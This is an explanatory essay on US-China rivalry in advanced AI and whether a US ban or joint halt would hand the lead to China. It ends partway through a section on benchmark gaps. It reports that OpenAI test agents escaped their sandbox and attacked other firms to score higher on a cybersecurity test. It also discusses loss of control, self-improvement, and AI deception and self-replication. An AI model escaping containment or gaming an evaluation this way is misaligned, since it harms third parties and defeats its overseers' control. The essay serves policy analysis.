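# US-China competition in advanced AI and whether a ban would leave the field to authoritarian states

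## Proposals to halt advanced AI and the objection about China

The United States and China are the two leading countries in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with American companies ahead. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some politicians have asked governments to ban, pause or slow work on the most capable AI systems because they fear that people could lose control of them. The most common objection is that if the United States held back, China would carry on, take the lead and use the technology for authoritarian ends. The American president, the Speaker of the House and the Treasury Secretary each made a version of this objection within six days in September 2026.

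### The systems in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running a learning procedure on enormous amounts of data using specialised chips. The computing power this takes is called compute. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that companies gather the chips "in the hundreds of thousands, and soon, in the millions". Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Compute matters to any proposal for a halt because chips and data centres are physical, so a government can count them or refuse to sell them, which is much harder to do with ideas or code.

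Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Nobody has built it, though several companies are trying. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about something a little less capable in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls it "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A law that banned superintelligence but allowed powerful AI would have to distinguish between them, and there is no agreed test for doing so.

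Since September 2026 the US government has, confusingly, used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November covers the testing of advanced models and communication about serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). It contains no commitment to slow AI development or to forgo superintelligence.

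Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for expecting it in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Engineers grow these systems from data rather than writing them line by line, so they can test what a model is good at but cannot tell why it behaves as it does. Miotti thinks research on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want, is falling far behind the growth of capabilities. If that continues, he argues, someone will eventually build a system that can overpower any institution that might have corrected it, without knowing what goals the system will pursue.

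Recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build more capable AI, which then does the same, would leave less time to fix any of this. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the process was starting across the industry. Anthropic had given a similar warning in June, which some critics doubted (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

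An actual incident also supports the fear of losing control. On July 21, 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of their sealed environment, got onto the internet and attacked at least two other firms. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that they did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm, and he thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He thinks the risk is real and hard to remove, though he does not think that AI systems are bound to turn on people, or even that theory makes it probable. Miotti thinks that no technical solution is in sight, and this difference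 explains much of why Amodei wants a slower pace and Miotti wants a prohibition.

### Ban, joint halt, pause and pacing

Proposals differ in which countries they bind and what they require. A unilateral ban is one country's legal prohibition on building superintelligence, regardless of what other countries do. A joint halt is a stop that the United States and China both accept, by treaty or by matched steps. A pause is a temporary stop that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met, and it can be unilateral or joint. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

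Most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which cites PauseAI, in its judgement the most extreme organisation of the kind. Asked about China, PauseAI says that it primarily wants "an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China must sign. Critics nonetheless often argue as if a unilateral ban were the standard proposal. Miotti would have the United States prohibit superintelligence at home while working for an international agreement, whose members would respond to any outsider's attempt to build it with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He does not make the domestic ban wait for the international agreement, which makes a great deal of difference to the objection about China.

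Three public letters about halting advanced AI have each asked for something different. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because nobody would have known how to use the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that even a year or two of delay, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger.

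In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter soon counted over 50,000 signatories. They included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Neither condition for lifting the prohibition concerns other countries, so a reader can take the statement as a call for either a unilateral or a worldwide ban.

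The third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, and this time the signatories worked for the AI companies themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* printed the full text and the names. The letter had 1,224 signatories at first, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. An early tally put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, though senior people were well represented. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which they said the world does not yet have. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,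 which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought it far too soft.

The employees had already accounted for part of the objection about China. They wrote that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both stop. Companies reason the same way about one another. After Anthropic loosened its own safety policy earlier in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to a June article in Fortune (2026).

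### The objection in the words of those who make it

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The same day, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He instead wanted the companies to meet with Congress and find "the right balance", according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

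Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, has been blunter. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said in remarks quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. On September 8 he told an audience in Washington that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* interpreted the remark as aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. In American politics, the argument about China often serves purposes unrelated to superintelligence.

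Amodei gave the fullest version of this objection in the January essay. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Given the technology's economic and military value and the "lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism", he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. He would rather deny China advanced chips through export controls and let democracies use the time gained to build more carefully. Amodei runs a company that sells frontier models and competes with Chinese ones, so this conclusion serves his commercial interests. But his argument is more than a sales pitch, since he also thinks the technology could escape human control, and eight months later he was asking his own industry to slow down.

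### Five premises

The statements above run several claims together. Pulled apart, the argument against stopping goes like this:

1. If the United States stopped developing the most advanced AI, China would go on.
2. China would then overtake the United States.
3. No agreement to stop could be checked or enforced in China.
4. A Chinese lead would be much worse for freedom than an American one.
5. That harm outweighs the danger of going on.

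Nobody quoted here defends all five premises at length. Bessent's remark about pausing expresses premise 1, and Johnson's remark about China "overlapping" expresses premise 2. Amodei supplies premise 3. Bessent had premise 4 in mind when he told a House committee in September, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Anthropic states premise 4 more formally in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI.

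Premise 5 usually goes unstated, and it is easier for some speakers to defend than for others. Trump said that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he is right, there is hardly any danger to weigh against a Chinese lead. Amodei cannot argue that way because he accepts that the danger is real. Soares, a campaigner, described experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put the chance at 90% or more. This is his summary, not a survey, but someone at the top of that range could accept the first four premises and still want the United States to stop. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" also depends on the winner being able to control what it built, which people who fear loss of control deny.

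The objection is strongest against a unilateral ban. Such a ban leaves China free by definition, so premise 3 hardly matters and the case rests on the other four. Premise 2 depends on the length of the stop and the size of the American lead, measured in months between the best American and the best Chinese systems. Suppose the lead is *L* months, both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and American developers slow to a fraction *s* of that speed while Chinese developers keep theirs. The lead then lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months. If the lead were six months, for example, a complete stop (*s* = 0) would use it up in six months and half speed would use it up in twelve. A short pause or mild pacing can therefore end before the lead runs out, but a permanent ban cannot. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts this limit on his own plan, acknowledging that Chinese projects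 could move ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead allows.

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast without American frontier models to follow. But Bessent himself says that Chinese models "distill from the US models", meaning that their developers train them on the outputs of stronger American models. If much of China's speed comes from this, an American halt would slow China too.

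The argument needs a different basis when the proposal is a joint halt, because premise 1 would be false if China stopped too. China may never sign, as an opponent can argue, but the United States can make its own halt conditional on China's and would then lose none of its lead if China refused. The risk to the United States is that China signs and continues in secret while American laboratories stand idle. By September, Amodei had partly changed his position on enforcement. He no longer treated the lack of it as settling the question and listed global coordination as the third step of his plan, but he wanted any agreement either to have strong verification (the means by which one state checks that another is complying) or to be so narrow that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. The case against a joint halt therefore depends on premise 3, which concerns whether anyone could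 detect a forbidden project in China before it succeeded and then get it stopped.

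## What China is trying to build and what limits it might accept

Whether China would continue if the United States stopped depends on what China is trying to build. A country can compete to use AI throughout its economy, to match the best American models, or to build superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would forbid only the last, though American politicians tend to call all three "the race". In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) recalls many conversations in which people in the AI industry said they were not China experts, then defended an American strategy that rests on a claim about China.

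### AI throughout the economy

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing a race to China to this plan. The targets for 2030 are mostly economic. *Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, puts them at a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. Beijing therefore expects at least ten times as much from the industries that use AI as from the companies that make it.

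RAND listed an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centres, and state-backed laboratories and pilot zones in cities from Shanghai to Shenzhen. Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance were investing tens of billions of dollars of their own. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone had a planned budget of $100–500 billion. RAND found some of the Chinese effort wasteful, particularly how AI chips were allocated to companies, but expected it to keep China at least a close second. A government that thought superintelligence was near and decisive would presumably spend more. However, the figures date from June 2025 and exclude any secret government spending.

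China's biggest AI policy of recent years is the "AI+" initiative, meaning AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks Americans instead judge every new development by whether it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though definitions vary a great deal. Sheehan also told Thompson that AI is "far and away the technology [the Chinese] care the most about", so Thompson probably goes too far when he calls the Chinese approach to technology polytheistic and the American one monotheistic.

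China's current (fifteenth) five-year plan continues the same policy. Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), quotes its instruction to deepen and extend AI+ in order to transform production and improve governance. Yang was writing for a magazine that appears on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Yang argues that people really want a technical system that extends human abilities, not a second kind of mind independent of them. In Marxist terms, Yang writes, AI is an instrument of production with no consciousness or moral responsibility. Yang warns that both the fear of machines replacing people and the belief that algorithms can solve everything could lead to strategic mistakes.

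If Beijing's planners agree with Yang, they have little reason to want superintelligence and would give up little they value by accepting a ban on it. How much they would give up depends on the ban's threshold, because the models that run a factory and the models just short of superintelligence need similar chips and similar training. But most of what the Chinese government says it wants from AI is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, even a permanent one.

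### Matching the best American models

China could use AI in its factories without having the world's best models, but its leaders want to catch up in those as well. On September 13, 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about AI in state media. According to the summary in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), he sees AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Xi has also said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally.

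The release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software automatically, alarmed Beijing, and officials pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. In August, Zhipu, a Beijing developer known abroad as Z.ai, claimed that it had. In this case an American advance gave Chinese officials both the motive and the target, which is slight evidence against the idea that they would push just as hard if American companies stopped producing such models.

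Some Chinese insiders say their field is better at following than at leading. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, spoke about this in January 2026 at a Beijing summit hosted by Zhipu and Tsinghua University. He said that once someone has proven a thing can be done, many talented people in China rush to do it better and can usually work it out within months. Few, he said, will take up a problem such as continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. He blamed the economic environment, business conditions and culture (translated in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Yang also criticizes "following-style innovation" and wants China to lead, while admitting that it still depends on others for its best training chips.

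Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories also expect to follow American companies on safety. The laboratories see those companies struggling with alignment and security and think they can adopt whatever solutions emerge. If they are right, catching up later is cheaper and safer than leading. But if American companies have not solved these problems by the time Chinese developers reach the dangerous capabilities, there will be no solutions to adopt.

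Chinese engineers are also less frightened of AI than their American counterparts. Some told Mint that they trail American laboratories by months or more and that the technology is too immature for an existential threat to be more than a distant concern. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are further ahead. Researchers who have not been frightened by their own systems are less likely to press their government to accept a joint halt.

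### General AI and self-improvement

Several experts used to insist that neither the Chinese government nor Chinese labs were putting serious resources into AGI. Thompson thinks this is now much less certain. He points to the leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of all its departments to pursue this goal, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Moonshot, another leading developer, also names AGI as its goal. Chorzempa believes Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most observers think, though he calls himself an outlier.

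Interest in self-improving AI is widespread. In March Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors that she expected "self-evolution" to be the field's main trend in the coming year and could already see a practical path to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In September researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a road map called "The Last AI Built by Humans".

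CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a road map in which AI at first only carries out improvements that human engineers have designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and later works out what new information or experience it needs. In the final stage, it keeps refining the methods by which it improves. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects one of its own answers does not qualify. The researchers give no timetable, but they expect self-improvement to be easier to achieve in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery. They want each update to be shown safe in verified testing environments before anyone deploys it.

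Zhipu has set out the most ambitious public goals. On July 11, 2026, its co-founder, Tang Jie, sent staff a letter announcing a "Touch High" plan, under which the company would spend two years aiming at AGI without chasing short-term profit. According to a summary of the letter on the Korean site OhmyNews, *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, Tang wants models that can carry out plans lasting months or years, agents that can run a company without people, and systems that write their own code, prepare their own data and train themselves. In September, Zhipu said that about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round, so at most $3 billion, would go to its next generation of models and a "fully self-training system".

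Tang's idea of AGI is much more ambitious than the usual one. He means a system equal to the sum of all human intelligence and able to create knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. He also borrows a calculation from a Google DeepMind paper, which assumes that no single model ever surpasses a human but that the number of copies anyone can run grows tenfold each year. After five years there would be 100 million copies, which implies a starting point of about 1,000. Because the copies would share one underlying brain and could effortlessly pass on what they learned, Tang regards them as collectively equivalent to superintelligence. By this reckoning, a ban that only forbade individual models smarter than people would not cover his project at all.

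There are reasons to be careful about concluding that China is racing to superintelligence. Qian, who has studied Chinese scientists' writing on the subject, finds that they tend to expect human-level AI to come slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, whereas Americans imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. She connects this difference to China's deep robotics supply chain and smaller supply of advanced chips. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Tang's letter does not fit that description well. But his forecasts deserve the same skepticism as those of American executives, because he also has shareholders to impress. OhmyNews reported that Zhipu's market value had risen about thirteenfold since it listed.

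All of these people speak for companies or laboratories. The state plans describe an economic programme, and Thompson found it unclear whether the Chinese government sees AI as central to geopolitical dominance the way Washington does. So a modest form of premise 1 is true. After a unilateral American ban, Chinese developers would be free to continue, some have announced that they intend to, and nobody in Beijing has shown any sign of wanting to stop them. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the Chinese state is already running a national project to build superintelligence and would complete it alone. The state might start one if it came to think superintelligence was near, and it could conceivably draw that conclusion from an American ban.

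### Who gains from the picture of a race

Some critics think American companies are largely responsible for the idea that China is racing to AGI. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace how companies used China to argue for whatever they wanted at the time. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

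There was also money in warning about China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir, a software company whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read 2024 essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion.

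The article acknowledges that some of the people who spread the story had legitimate concerns. Its publisher, Transformer, also has an interest in the debate, which it discloses. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, made a related case in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He objects to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead that nobody can ever challenge. He argues that this belief turned a general worry about the misuse of AI into a campaign against one country. He also points out that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race between the United States and China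 could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo supports his argument by describing China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with little or no link to the military, but he gives no way to check this, and he too has interests here because he advises businesses on China.

A rivalry can be real regardless of who profits from talking about it. American companies exaggerated China's ambition in AI, but that ambition already existed, and the State Council set it out in its 2017 plan. Chen Yixin was addressing Chinese readers when he described AI as a battleground. Sheehan, who is not enthusiastic about the race, told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real. But he doubts that superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage, because specialists in nuclear security find it hard to believe that it would let China disarm the United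 States.

The critics have a stronger case about the past than the present. They show that American executives were describing a Chinese race to AGI well before there was much evidence for one. But Triolo himself calls the race a "self-fulfilling prophecy", and such a prophecy eventually makes itself true. Zhipu's self-training project exists, even if years of American talk about AGI helped to inspire it. The critique still gives good reason to treat an American executive's claim that China will never stop as weak evidence about China.

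### Limits that Beijing has proposed and rejected

Chinese leaders have been asking for international rules on AI for some time. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. Analysts saw the summit as a chance for Xi to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation. By July 2026, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Such an organisation would give China diplomatic influence even if it never limited anyone's AI.

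Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July went further on safety. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes him calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control". He then asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Mint took this as a veiled reference to American chip controls. Those controls constrain Chinese AI more than any other policy, so China would probably raise them in any negotiation over limits.

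Chinese officials have also warned about losing control of AI. The country's cyberspace regulator updates its AI Safety Governance Framework each year. In the 2025 edition, quoted by Mint, it warned that AI might undergo sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 edition, it added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. These concerns are close to the ones that lead Miotti to ask for a ban, but the Chinese government has not proposed one.

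A July 2026 commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), helps explain how both can be true. Zhong was responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong compares the agents to a pupil who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely, notes that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is sceptical, and concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real.

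But Zhong rules out refusing to develop AI, and instead proposes speeding up governance while development continues, with clear limits on what agents may decide and records of what they do. Zhong thinks the European Union regulates so strictly that it harms innovation, and blames the escape on an American preference for markets over safety. On this view, loss of control is mainly an American problem, so Chinese developers have no particular reason to stop.

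Two days after Amodei's September essay appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals to slow down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Amodei had also argued in the essay that the United States should keep its chip controls and take other measures to slow China, so to Beijing the proposal looked like an American company asking for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. The ministry's response is good evidence that China would reject such an arrangement, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to an offer of equal limits on both sides.

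Chinese state media have occasionally published calls for a slower pace. In an interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper (人民日报, 2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that humanity might not need international cooperation to create the first superintelligence but would need it to make superintelligence safe for everybody. He wanted an international body with real power to carry out its decisions, and said he would rather slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than rush for quick results. China Daily published the interview in English in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the heading "Better slow than sorry", with an editor's note about the open letter calling for a prohibition. This was one scientist's opinion, but People's Daily printed it, so calling for a slower pace is evidently not forbidden.

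Scientists from the two countries also meet unofficially. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua University, joined the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and others at the Royal Society in London. They warned that on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, as Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026) reported. They asked governments to work together against this threat and the misuse of biology. Such groups threaten Beijing as much as Washington, so countering them is easier to agree on than the pace of AI development.

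In November, four days before Trump described his meeting with Xi to reporters, Qiushi warned of an "intelligence explosion", the runaway process that might follow from recursive self-improvement. It said AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In the reactions jacquesthibs collected, Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. More cautious readers thought it might be the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. The translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence.

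The Qiushi article should change how one thinks about premise 1. Because the Party's own theory journal has described the danger to Party members, it is now hard to argue that the Chinese leadership would never accept limits because it does not believe in the danger. The article does not call for slowing down, however, and Zhong's commentary suggests that in July the leadership still did not think the danger near enough to act on.

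Beijing can restrain its companies. It already makes them censor their chatbots, and ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Tang promises in his letter that Zhipu's AI will be loyal to the laws of the state. In November, he described AI self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*).

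### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the American statement. The agreement was the first step of its kind on a subject China had long resisted discussing. But it was an easy promise to make, since neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance.

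When Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the areas where the two countries could work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) could not establish how the White House had responded. After Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Asia Times found Chinese commentators who attributed the American interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and some Americans evidently explain China's interest in the same way.

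Xi visited Washington in September. In a fact sheet, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" intended "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments would meet again by November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

The Chinese account matches the American one on the dialogue and the channel but differs on terminology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using the term "artificial intelligence" in its own statement. The difference is trivial in itself, but two governments that disagree over a name would find it much harder to agree on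 the definition of a forbidden AI system.

The channel was also unfinished. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would call for its use or what each government would tell the other. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suspected this modest result was close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said cooperation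 is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Trump made clear as the visit ended that he had not agreed to slow down, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He did not want to share American technology either, because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A Chinese official could quote him to argue China's version of premise 1, that the Americans would carry on whatever China did.

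The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the next APEC summit. Bessent told CNBC the following day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general. It reports Xi saying the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This could cover the military decisions Bessent described, or Xi could have been repeating the phrase he used in July.

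By Bessent's account, the new understanding is broader than the one Biden reached, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since a government can decide for itself which military actions are "major". Bessent stressed that a rule about human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition, on which he said, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

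Trump was warmer, telling reporters on November 20 that he and Xi would put in place "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided that these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd's newspaper asked the White House for more detail about the agreement but had received no answer by publication. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Trump had told the APEC meeting only days earlier that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. These positions are compatible if the guardrails are bilateral measures on hotlines and weapons, but hard to reconcile if they are supposed to restrain the companies. Veja also reported that the details of the September incident channel were still to be settled.

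None of this commits either country to slow down. In the public accounts of these meetings, neither government accepts a limit on the size of training runs or on models' capabilities, and neither agrees to let the other inspect a data centre. A company in either country could build superintelligence without breaking any of the understandings. Washington has not offered a halt in any of these talks, so they don't prove, as is often claimed, that China would never accept one. Beijing has turned down a slowdown that would have left American companies ahead, but its answer to a halt on equal terms is unknown.

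## How far ahead the United States is

How soon China could overtake an American AI industry halted by a ban depends on the size of the American lead, which can be measured in at least four ways. The best Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones. The United States has five to twenty times as much computing power, depending on what one counts. It also earns far more from AI, but Chinese models are cheaper and very widely used. There is hardly any public evidence about which country leads in military use.

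### Months between comparable models

The usual way to measure the lead is to take a Chinese model, find the first American model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so anyone who planned a pause around the average could be badly wrong.

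The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. V4 Pro's estimated ability was about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

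DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI found much of the difference on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that developers' own scores average five percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. CAISI also has a stake in the results, since its parent agency is tasked with advancing American leadership in AI. But it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

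*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a smaller gap in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as an Anthropic model released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as an American model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. It warned that Chinese developers might not match the latest American jumps in hacking ability as quickly.

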